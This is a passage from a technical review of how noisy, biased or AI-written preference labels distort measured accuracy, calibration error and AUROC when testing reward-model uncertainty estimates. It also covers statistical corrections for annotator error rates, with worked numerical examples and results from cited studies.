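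| The observed error is truly | The observed correct prediction is truly | Share of comparisons | Chance that the observed error has the higher uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | (1 − c)(1 − d) = 0.540 | A |
| correct | correct | c(1 − d) = 0.414 | 1/2 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − c)d = 0.026 | 1/2 |
| correct | wrong | cd = 0.020 | 1 − A |

When both predictions are truly correct or both are truly wrong, either is equally likely to have the higher score. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

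measured AUROC = (1 − c − d)A + (c + d)/2

With these labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.520 × 0.80 + 0.240 = 0.656. A perfect uncertainty score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.76.

The formula assumes that, among correct predictions, a label is equally likely to be flipped whatever the uncertainty score, and that the same holds among genuine errors. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) proved an equivalent relation for classifiers trained on corrupted labels. They credit Menon and colleagues (2015) with first showing that this kind of corruption does not change which classifier has the best AUROC.

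A simpler formula appears in a study of how researchers test the uncertainty of language models, by Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*:

measured AUROC = (1 − 2e)A + e

This gives 0.70 in the example instead of 0.66. The derivation assumes that errors and correct predictions are equally common, in which case c and d both equal e and the two formulas agree. Reward models are usually right more often than wrong, so the simpler formula understates how much wrong labels lower the measured AUROC. The table shows the size of this understatement for a flip rate of 0.161 and a true AUROC of 0.80.

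| True accuracy | c | d | 1 − c − d | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.678 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.309 | 0.076 | 0.615 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.434 | 0.046 | 0.520 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.633 | 0.021 | 0.346 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.785 | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.56 |

AUROC on noisy labels is therefore a poor way to compare the uncertainty estimates of two reward models. If one model is right 70% of the time and the other 90%, and both have a true AUROC of 0.80, label noise makes the more accurate model's AUROC look lower.

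The ranking score in *RewardUQ* has a similar weakness. With α = 0, it is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of errors that are confident, and random label flips shrink that difference by the same factor, 1 − c − d. Gains in the score shrank as models grew. Mistakes in RewardBench's labels could help explain this, along with overconfidence, because such mistakes matter more as accuracy rises. *RewardUQ* does not test whether label mistakes contributed, and its chosen α of 0.2 gives some credit for accuracy, which would partly hide their effect.

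Wrong labels distort selective accuracy less. It is ordinary accuracy on a subset of pairs, so randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies any improvement by 1 − 2e, however accurate the model is. If e is 1/6 and setting aside the most uncertain half of the pairs raises true accuracy from 80% to 92%, measured accuracy rises from 70% to 78%.

### Why random flips preserve the ranking but hide differences

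Two uncertainty scores for the same reward model share predictions and labels, so c and d are the same for both. The formula is then a straight line that slopes upwards as long as c + d is below 1, which is true whenever annotators are right more often than wrong, so the better uncertainty score keeps the higher expected AUROC.

The gap between them narrows, though. True AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.656 and 0.630. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of an AUROC on 1,000 such pairs is about 0.02, with or without the label mistakes. Because the difference has roughly halved, researchers need nearly four times as many pairs to detect it. If annotators' mistakes are independent, majority labels recover much of the loss. The true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.73 with three votes per pair and 0.76 with five.

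### When the mistakes fall on hard pairs

Annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs, and on some pairs they split evenly. For example, suppose half the pairs in a test set are clear and always labeled correctly, while the other half have random labels. If a reward model is right on 85% of the clear pairs and matches the label on half of the others, the randomly labeled pairs account for 77% of its observed errors and 37% of its observed correct predictions.

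The first of two invented uncertainty scores, the dispute score, is high on every coin-flip pair and low on every clear pair. The second, the error score, is high on every genuine error among the clear pairs and low everywhere else. On the clear pairs alone, the AUROC is 0.50 for the dispute score and 1.00 for the error score.

On the whole test set the order reverses. When a score has only two values, its AUROC is

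0.5 + (share of errors flagged − share of correct predictions flagged) / 2

The dispute score flags 77% of the observed errors and 37% of the observed correct predictions, for an AUROC of 0.70. The error score flags 23% of the observed errors and no correct predictions, for an AUROC of 0.62. Selective accuracy is also higher with the dispute score. If researchers set aside the most uncertain half of the pairs, breaking ties at random, accuracy on the rest is 85% with the dispute score and 73% with the error score.

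How misleading this is depends on why annotators split evenly on the disputed pairs. Suppose these pairs have true answers, annotators are only guessing at them, and the reward model is right on 85% of these pairs too. Then the dispute score contains no information about genuine errors. Its true AUROC is 0.50 and the error score's is 0.75, but the dispute score ranks higher when both are measured against the noisy labels. If annotators split because their tastes differ, the dispute score does measure something real, because no model could reliably predict a single vote on those pairs. It would still be a bad guide to which pairs need more annotation, since the reward model learns little from another vote on an evenly split pair.

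Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for label errors that depend on the example, but it would not reveal this problem. The formula still uses a value of one half for comparisons between two truly correct predictions, one of which has the wrong label. That value is right only if mislabelled predictions have the same uncertainty scores as the others. In the version of the example with true answers, all the mislabelled predictions are on disputed pairs, so the dispute score is higher for the mislabelled prediction in 83% of those comparisons. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.50 for the dispute score, but the measured value is 0.70.

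Restricting the test to unanimous pairs helps, but with few votes per pair, some coin flips remain. With three votes, a quarter of the coin flips come out unanimous by chance, and they make up a fifth of the unanimous pairs. On those unanimous pairs, the dispute score would get 0.66 and the error score 0.77, so the error score would at least rank higher, as it should.

### What this means for margins and ensemble spread

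A small margin can act like the dispute score if the reward model has learned which pairs annotators disagree on. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels had smaller margins than one trained on hard labels.

Ensemble spread, by contrast, is meant to measure uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* assumes that each answer has one fixed underlying reward and that all the randomness in the labels comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, so this uncertainty is entirely epistemic. An ensemble that measured it perfectly would have a small spread on a pair it had learned well, even if annotators were evenly split. A test with one vote per pair would still count half of the ensemble's predictions on such evenly split pairs as errors that the spread failed to detect.

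A margin can therefore have a higher AUROC than an ensemble's spread without detecting more genuine errors. How often this happens depends on how the reward model was trained. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the margin would gain little on pairs where annotators prefer different responses, but more on pairs that most annotators called a tie. If a test requires annotators to choose a winner on those tied pairs, their labels will be close to random, and flagging them will raise the margin's AUROC.

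None of this shows that ensemble spread is the better detector. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models from different random starting points on preferences generated by a third, "gold" reward model. On ordinary answers, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05. Disagreement was informative mainly when it was high. The experiment measured the quality of single answers, not errors on pairs, so it is indirect evidence. If the same pattern holds for pairs, spread would flag a few predictions well and carry little information about the rest, much like the error score.

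The confidence rule in *RewardUQ* mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, since it treats a prediction with a tiny margin as unconfident even when the ensemble's members nearly agree. A method can therefore score better on disputed pairs because of its margins, and the ranking score does not distinguish this from better estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

### When labels and uncertainty scores share a bias

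Label mistakes do the most harm when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied this problem in question answering. A language model answers a question, and an uncertainty method estimates how unsure the model is. A correctness function then labels the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, much as annotators supply the labels for preference pairs.

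The shared bias in their study is length. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris." ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, measures word overlap. Its F1 version penalises extra words, so this correct answer scores only 0.29, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, and is marked wrong. A common uncertainty method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. When the correctness function marks the long answer wrong and the uncertainty method gives it a high uncertainty score, the test counts a correct answer as a detected error.

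Santilli and colleagues analyse two cases. For mistakes by the correctness function that are independent of the uncertainty score, they derive an expression that simplifies to the general formula above and conclude that the expected ranking of methods is preserved. In the second case, the function tends to pass confident answers and fail uncertain ones, regardless of whether they are correct. Each of the four kinds of comparison then favours the uncertainty method more often than it should. The opposite tendency makes them favour it less often than they should. The size of the distortion depends on the method, so the ranking can change.

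The paper concludes that mistakes in the method's favour push the measured AUROC above the true one, which is slightly more than this argument proves. The argument shows only that they push it above the value that independent mistakes would give. That value is itself too low, so a weak shared bias may not raise the measured AUROC to the true one. A shared bias also doesn't always change the ranking, since two methods with the same bias could keep their order. But researchers who don't know how strong the bias is can't tell whether their ranking is right.

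The experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. The team tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions, on four question sets and four language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The correctness functions included measures of word overlap, measures of similarity in meaning, and language-model judges. Changing only the correctness function changed both the methods' AUROCs and their ranking. Answer length, included as a baseline uncertainty score, was competitive under the word-overlap and similarity measures but came last under the language-model judges.

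The researchers checked the correctness functions against human judgements of 450 answers from one of the models, 150 from each of three question sets. Four annotators judged each answer. The language-model judges agreed best with people. Many of the other functions depended heavily on the cut-off between right and wrong, and the best cut-off varied with the question set and the wordiness of the answers. A bad cut-off could make a function give nearly every answer the same mark. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty methods for language models, also found that rankings became unstable when the correctness function was flawed.

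Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges because these judges showed the least length bias. However, they warn that if the same model is both the judge and part of the uncertainty method, its mistakes are likely to be correlated with the uncertainty scores, which could make the method look better than it is.

### Choosing a correctness function to suit the method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent rank by picking a favourable correctness function. They compared 14 uncertainty methods and counted how often each was among the top three. The table shows six of the methods. One column gives reference figures, which average over several language-model judges. The other gives the figures with the correctness function that helped each method most.

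| Uncertainty method | In the top three, reference | In the top three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Entropy over sampled answers | 0% | 18.8% |
| TokenSAR (tokens weighted by importance) | 6.2% | 6.2% |

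All the methods except TokenSAR gained. The experiment shows that a researcher could raise a method's score by deliberately choosing a favorable correctness function. It doesn't show that researchers have done this, but an innocent choice could have the same effect.

Some of the mistakes came from how the scoring software handles short answers. The standard implementations of two word-overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, return zero if either the model's answer or the reference answer is too short (fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, fewer than four for BLEU). Most reference answers in the question sets had one or two words, so these measures marked many answers wrong regardless of whether they were right.

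Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges, with different models, prompts and random samples, so that results depend less on any one judge. Researchers calculate the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, about the size of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten added little benefit. Judging cost about $40 for the whole study.

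These figures describe variation between judges, not how far their average is from the truth. The researchers drew judgements at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 per answer, so averaging four of them was bound to halve the standard deviation. A mistake common to the whole pool would stay in the average however many judgements they drew.

Averaging AUROCs across judges doesn't undo the pull towards 0.5 either. If five judges each flip 16.1% of labels at random, each gives an expected AUROC of 0.656 in the running example, and so does their average. Taking a majority vote on each label and then computing one AUROC would give 0.76, provided that the judges' mistakes are independent, because voting reduces the number of wrong labels. Averaging does reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks.

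Disagreement among judges can also expose faulty reference answers. In one dataset, the researchers inspected the 15 questions on which the judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year. Another asked what kind of animal the margay and caracal are, and the reference answer was "(Wild) at".

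Judges did worse when a good answer could be very different from the reference. One such task asks for text that meets set constraints, so a program can check each answer exactly. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, gave a ranking of the uncertainty methods that correlated with the ranking from the exact check.

### Good judges can still give a bad ranking

The obvious safeguard is to check the judge against people, but few researchers do. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Of the 61 that used automatic judging, 14 compared the judge with human judgements.

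Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty methods using human labels and compared that ranking with those from a range of automatic judges. They used 300 questions, in three sets of 100, and answers from four language models. They grouped the judges by F1, which measures how well a judge's labels match human ones. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set, the best method's AUROC was 0.04 lower with good judges than with human labels, and 0.12 lower with bad judges. The worst method's AUROC hardly changed with good judges and rose by 0.12 with bad ones.

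Random mistakes would explain part of this, since they pull all AUROCs towards 0.5 and lower the highest ones most. Some of the drop may also come from picking the "best" method on only 100 answers, where a method can rank first partly by chance. But random mistakes can't raise an AUROC that is already above 0.5. For one model, the worst method's AUROC rose from 0.67 with human labels to an average of 0.96 with the bad judges' labels, so the judges' mistakes must have been related to that method's uncertainty scores.

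Judges with similar F1 scores, even around 0.8 to 0.9, could produce quite different rankings. F1 measures how many mistakes a judge makes, but the ranking also depends on whether those mistakes fall on confident or uncertain answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend validating a judge within the uncertainty test, by computing the AUROCs with human labels, then with the judge's labels, and comparing the two rankings.

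### Preference labels written by AI judges

None of these three studies used preference pairs. Their formulas still apply to preference pairs, because they depend only on which predictions the labels mark as errors, but the effects may differ in size. Any conclusion drawn here about AI-written preference labels is inferred from question-answering results.

Preference labels may be more exposed to shared bias than question-answering labels. A judge of preference pairs often has only the two answers and its own standards, without the reference answer that the question-answering judges had. Santilli and colleagues' finding that language-model judges have little length bias may therefore not hold for preferences. Many reward models also learn from AI-written labels, so they can pick up the judge's biases directly. Santilli and colleagues warn about a similar situation, in which one language model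 is both the judge and part of the uncertainty method.

Suppose a reward model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. It gets 100 pairs wrong because it favours long answers and another 100 wrong for unrelated reasons. Two uncertainty scores flag different predictions:

| Reward model's predictions | Pairs | Flagged by score 1 | Flagged by score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong because of length | 100 | 0 | 100 |
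| Wrong for other reasons | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With correct labels, both scores have an AUROC of 0.65. Suppose an AI judge writes the labels instead, and its only errors are the same 100 mistakes about length that the reward model makes. Those pairs now count as correct predictions, so measured accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The AUROC of score 1 rises to 0.91, while that of score 2 falls to 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

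A small margin would probably behave like score 1, since a reward model that strongly favours long answers will have a wide margin when it wrongly picks one. Ensemble spread may not do better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement within an ensemble helps detect errors specific to one member but not errors that all members share. If every member learned from the same AI-written labels, all of them may favour length, and their spread on those pairs will be small. Developers would then see neither an error nor a high uncertainty score.

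Real judges and reward models won't share their mistakes this completely, but there is evidence that language models share many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models' answers to grade other models on multiple-choice questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of models better than itself. By analogy, if a reward model corrected some of its teacher's mistakes, those predictions would be counted as errors, and an uncertainty score that was low on them would appear to miss errors.

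Label bias may already have affected published tests of reward-model uncertainty. *RewardUQ* chose each method's settings using held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the AI-rated dataset that also supplied the training pairs. Among the settings with low calibration error, it picked those with the highest ranking score. A bias in the AI ratings could therefore have shaped both the reward models and the choice of settings. The final test on RewardBench is more independent, though GPT-4 also decided some of its labels.

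Adding more AI judges helps less when they make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because shared errors were ignored.

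Faulty gold labels can cause part of the measured correlation between judges' errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that noise in the measure of true quality shows up as an error common to every judge. If a gold label is wrong, all the judges that were right appear to have made the same mistake.

Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. For preference pairs, the trusted labels would have to come from people who don't share the judges' bias, or from pairs constructed to have a known answer. Ordinary crowdworkers may not be enough, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive, and an AI judge might do the same. A small trusted set can also miss small distortions. With 100 trusted pairs and 20 genuine errors, the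 sampling error of an AUROC is about 0.06. The jump from 0.65 to 0.91 in the length example would stand out, but a distortion of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed, even though it is enough to reorder two similar methods.

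## Estimators that correct for label noise

Researchers can also use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the ordinary labels are wrong. With that error rate and some simple arithmetic, they can use a score measured on noisy labels to estimate the score that correct labels would have given. The estimate is right on average if the error rate is accurate and the errors are random, but with preference labels at least one of these conditions often fails.

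### Replacing each label with a corrected value

Suppose a label is 1 if the annotator picked the reward model's favoured answer and 0 if not. With a flip rate of 0.161, the labels average 0.839 over pairs where the favoured answer really is better and 0.161 over pairs where it is worse. Correct labels would average 1 and 0. To get those averages from the noisy labels, subtract 0.161 from every label and divide by 0.678, the distance between the two averages:

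corrected label = (label − e) / (1 − 2e)

A label of 1 becomes 1.237 and a label of 0 becomes −0.237. When the favoured answer is better, 83.9% of the labels become 1.237 and the rest become −0.237, so the average is 1. When it is worse, the proportions are reversed and the average is 0. The correction doesn't make the label for any single pair more reliable, but it makes the average over many pairs accurate.

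The idea dates back at least to the 1970s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects accuracy measured by AI judges with a formula it credits to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out a version for any bounded loss, so that a classifier could learn from noisy labels as if they were correct. With a single flip rate, it is

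corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

A reward model with a p of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if the label matches its choice and 0.9025 if it doesn't. The correction changes these scores to −0.211 and 1.116. When the model's choice is right, the corrected scores average 0.0025 over the label noise, which is the score a correct label would give. The correction can also change which p scores better. On pairs where the favoured answer is better 95% of the time, noisy labels give a p of 0.805 a better expected Brier score than the correct p of 0.95. After correction, the expected score is 0.069 for a p of 0.805 and 0.048 for the correct p, so the correct p scores better.

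On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues trained classifiers that were more than 88% accurate even though 40% of the training labels were wrong. Their theory assumes the label error rates are known, but in their experiments they tuned these rates on held-out data. Someone testing a reward model can't do that, because the rate that gives the model its best score may not be the true one.

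### Recovering accuracy, calibration and AUROC

For accuracy, averaging the corrected labels amounts to inverting the formula for measured accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

After correction, a measured accuracy of 0.703 becomes 0.542 / 0.678 = 0.80. The same formula works for the observed frequency in a calibration bin, where 0.805 becomes 0.644 / 0.678 = 0.95.

AUROC takes two steps, because the distortion depends on the reward model's true accuracy as well as the flip rate. The corrected accuracy of 0.80 and the flip rate first give the shares of mislabelled predictions, which as before are c = 0.434 of the observed errors and d = 0.046 of the observed correct predictions. Then

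true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − c − d)

which turns 0.656 into 0.5 + 0.156 / 0.520 = 0.80. Researchers who only want to know which of two uncertainty scores ranks errors better for the same reward model can skip this. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that optimising AUROC on corrupted labels doesn't require knowing c or d. They matter when a paper reports the value itself, or compares it with the AUROC of a different reward model.

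The error rate e must be that of the labels used in the test. If three annotators each have a flip rate of 0.161 and make mistakes independently, their majority label is wrong on 6.9% of pairs, so e should be 0.069 for those labels. Using the single-annotator rate overcorrects, as it did for the travel plans in Qu et al.

### Noise-corrected ECE

Hanada and Futami extend the correction to annotators with different error rates and to the whole of ECE. Each annotator has a false-positive rate a, the probability of giving a label of 1 when the true label is 0. The probability of giving a 1 when the true label is 1 is b, so the false-negative rate is 1 − b. Their noise-corrected ECE works as follows:

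1. Convert each annotator's label A into (A − a) / (b − a), using that annotator's own rates.
2. For each pair, take a weighted average of the annotators' corrected labels.
3. Calculate ECE as usual, with the average corrected label in each bin in place of the observed frequency.

Any fixed weights that add up to 1 keep the average of the annotators' corrected labels correct, but some make it less noisy. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, the best weight for each is inversely proportional to the variance of their corrected labels around the truth. For an annotator who flips both labels at the same rate e, that variance is e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)². The variance is 0.29 for a flip rate of 0.161 and 0.06 for a flip rate of 0.05, so the more accurate annotator should get about five times the weight.

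With preference pairs, researchers can reduce each annotator's two unknown error rates to one by randomising the order of the answers and recording only whether the annotator picked the answer the reward model scored higher. Suppose an annotator leans towards whichever answer comes first, with an error rate of 0.22 when the second answer is better and 0.10 when the first is better. The higher-scored answer comes first half the time, so the annotator's chance of a mistake is the average of the two rates, 0.16, whether that answer is better or worse. Writing this single rate as e gives a = e and b = 1 − e.

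Randomising the order does not reduce the noise, since b − a is 0.68 either way. It also can't balance out a preference for some feature of the answers, such as length. If the annotator and the reward model both prefer long answers, the annotator will wrongly accept the favoured answer more often than wrongly reject it, and a and 1 − b will differ again.

The paper also proves that voting cannot replace the correction. If annotators' error rates don't depend on p, the average result of any fixed voting rule is a linear function of the true frequency m, and it equals m for every m only if the rule is never wrong. Collecting more pairs makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

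#### Three sources of error

Hanada and Futami bound the distance between their estimate and the true ECE by a sum of three terms. The first comes from binning, because opposite errors within a bin can cancel, and it shrinks as the bins get narrower. The second is sampling error, which shrinks with more test pairs but grows with the number of bins and with 1 / (b − a). The third comes from mistakes in the estimated error rates, and neither more test pairs nor narrower bins reduce it.

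The worst-case error bound is loose at realistic dataset sizes. With ten bins, one annotator per pair and a flip rate of 0.161, the sampling term alone is 0.12 for 3,000 pairs at 95% confidence, which is more than the ECE of most models in *RewardUQ*. Assuming a flip rate of 0.10 when the true rate is 0.161 can add as much as 0.076. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such a bound, so the experiments are a better guide to how well the method works.

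#### The experiments

The first experiment used artificial data and three simulated annotators with error rates between 6% and 18%. With 8,000 examples, half for estimating the error rates and half for measuring ECE, the ECE estimate was off by an average of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points for two predictors with true ECEs of 9.0% and 8.3%, and by 2.0 points for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Using all 8,000 examples for both purposes cut these errors to 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 points.

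The error is largest for the perfect predictor because ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance gaps can't cancel, and dividing by b − a widens them. With 100 pairs in each bin and a true frequency of about 0.75, a perfectly calibrated reward model would have an ECE of about 3.5% from chance alone with correct labels, and 5.5% with corrected ones. In another of Hanada and Futami's simulations, three recalibrated predictors had ECEs of 0.6%, 1.0% and 1.6% against the true probabilities. The corrected estimates were 2.3%, 2.2% and 2.2%, too close to tell the predictors apart.

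The second experiment tested recalibration on four real datasets, including records of income and credit-card default. The researchers randomly flipped the original labels to simulate two to four annotators. They then estimated the error rates from the simulated votes and the predictors' probabilities, and recalibrated six kinds of predictor. The table shows the average ECE against the original labels. "Bin by bin" means replacing each predicted probability with the average label in its bin.

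| Dataset | Before | Temperature, raw votes | Temperature, corrected labels | Bin by bin, raw votes | Bin by bin, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 19.1% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

Corrected labels did better than raw votes in every comparison, though temperature scaling still made calibration worse on MEPS. The simulated annotators made exactly the kind of mistakes the method assumes, so the table shows how well the correction works under good conditions.

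The third experiment used photographs from a dataset called CIFAR-10N, each labelled by three real annotators. The researchers reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Recalibrating bin by bin on raw votes raised ECE against the reference labels from 2.1% to 4.4%, while recalibrating on corrected labels lowered it to 0.5%. The noise-corrected estimator, which doesn't use the reference labels, gave 2.4%, 4.7% and 0.5% for the same three cases. The method therefore worked on human mistakes, although nobody had checked that they were independent. But people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a horse or a lorry, whereas many preference pairs have no clear answer.

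### Estimating unknown error rates

One set of labels is not enough to estimate how often those labels are wrong. If annotators pick the reward model's favoured answer less often than its probability p predicts, the model may be overconfident or the annotators may be careless. Hanada and Futami give two explanations for the same data. One has a label error rate of 20% and implies an ECE of 12.5%, and the other has an error rate of 10% and implies an ECE of 15.6%. No number of further labels from the same annotator would show which is right.

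Two annotators are not enough to determine error rates either, unless researchers know something more about them. If two people agree on 62% of pairs and each answer wins half the votes, their error rates could be 25% and 26%, or 2% and 37.5%. The earlier calculation of e from an agreement rate avoided this problem by assuming both annotators were equally accurate. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about doctors and recommends using three observers.

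**Three or more annotators.** If the answers appear in random order and annotators make independent mistakes, three agreement rates are enough to find three error rates. Write A₁₂ for the agreement rate of annotators 1 and 2, and so on. Then

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 81.5% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and 2 and 3 on 67.5%. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.9 and annotator 1's error rate, e₁, is 5%. The same calculation gives 15% for annotator 2 and 25% for annotator 3.

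*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), a paper about errors in patient records, introduced the standard method, which can also handle unequal false-positive and false-negative rates. The method starts from a guess at the error rates and repeats two steps. The first uses the current rates and the votes to calculate how likely each answer is to be the better one. The second re-estimates each annotator's rates, treating those probabilities as fractional true labels. With the three annotators above, if annotator 1, who is careful, prefers one answer and the two careless annotators prefer the other, annotator 1's choice is better with probability 0.53.

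The method assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true answer, that each annotator's error rates are the same on every pair, and that we know at least one annotator does better than chance. Without the last assumption, the votes are equally consistent with everyone being usually right and everyone being usually wrong. We can't test these assumptions with only three annotators. As *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains, three tests give eight possible patterns of results, and so seven independent counts, to estimate seven quantities. Four annotators give 15 independent counts for nine quantities, which allows some checking of the assumptions.

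Hanada and Futami's version also requires the same annotators to label every pair. Most preference datasets use a large pool of annotators, so researchers would have to estimate average rates for the pool or make further assumptions about which annotators label which pairs.

**Two annotators and two groups.** Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates if researchers apply them to two populations with different disease rates. Each test's positive rate differs between the populations, and the ratio of the two differences shows which test better separates the sick from the healthy. The covariance between the tests' results within each population provides the remaining information needed for the estimates.

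Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In another study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of cases.

Hanada and Futami form the two groups from the predictor's own probabilities. The method assumes that annotators have the same error rates in both groups. For preference pairs, one natural choice would be to compare pairs where the reward model scores the first answer higher with pairs where it scores the second higher. If the model is better than chance, the first answer will truly be better more often in the first group, and putting the answers in random order makes the groups equally hard on average. Separating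 confident predictions from doubtful ones would probably break the assumption, since pairs that are easy for the model may be easy for people too. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of a cattle disease, notes that the method's results can be very sensitive to wrong assumptions.

The table below compares the methods in the experiment with the four real datasets, where the true error rates were known. The last column is the average gap between noise-corrected ECE and ECE on the original labels.

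| Source of the error rates | Annotators | Typical error in the rates | Gap in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Votes alone (Dawid and Skene) | 3 | 0.017 | 0.6 |
| Votes and ten groups by p | 3 | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| Votes and ten groups by p | 2 | 0.017 | 0.6 |
| Votes and two groups (Hui and Walter) | 2 | 0.026 | 1.0 |

**A sample checked by experts.** The most direct method is to have experts label some of the pairs and count how often the ordinary labels differ. The experts must be right and the sample must resemble the rest of the test, but the annotators need not be independent. Walter and Irwig warn against treating a senior clinician as infallible, because this biases everyone else's estimated error rates. If an expert independently errs on 5% of pairs, annotators with a flip rate of 0.161 will appear to have a rate of 0.195. Correcting a measured accuracy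 of 0.703 for label noise then gives 0.83 instead of 0.80.

With 200 checked pairs, the standard error of the flip rate is 0.026, which alone gives the corrected accuracy a standard error of 0.023. Sampling error from another 1,000 pairs with ordinary labels raises the total to 0.031. Comparing the reward model directly with the experts on the same 200 pairs gives a smaller standard error, 0.028. The correction becomes worthwhile only with several thousand ordinary labels, and even then the gain is modest.

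### What the correction costs

Dividing by 1 − 2e also divides the random error, so standard errors grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e). At a flip rate of 0.161, this factor is 1.47, and restoring the original precision takes 1.47², or about 2.2, times as many pairs. For two equally accurate annotators, the required multiple of pairs is 1 / (2 × agreement − 1). It is 6.6 for Zhu and colleagues' designers, who agreed 57.6% of the time.

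Correcting AUROC increases the standard error more, because the divisor is 1 − c − d. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) derives an error bound that grows in the same way. In the running example the divisor is 0.520, so a standard error of 0.02 becomes nearly 0.04, and undoing the increase takes 3.7 times as many pairs.

These figures apply when the assumed flip rate is exactly right. The next table applies several assumed rates to the same measurements, whose true flip rate is 0.161.

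| Assumed flip rate | Accuracy | Frequency in the bin | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.703 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.754 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.161 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.90 |

Correcting with a flip rate that is too low still brings every score closer to its true value. The reward model looks better than it is when the rate is too high, and AUROC is the score most sensitive to this error. A developer who is unsure of the flip rate could report the scores for a range of plausible rates, as the table does.

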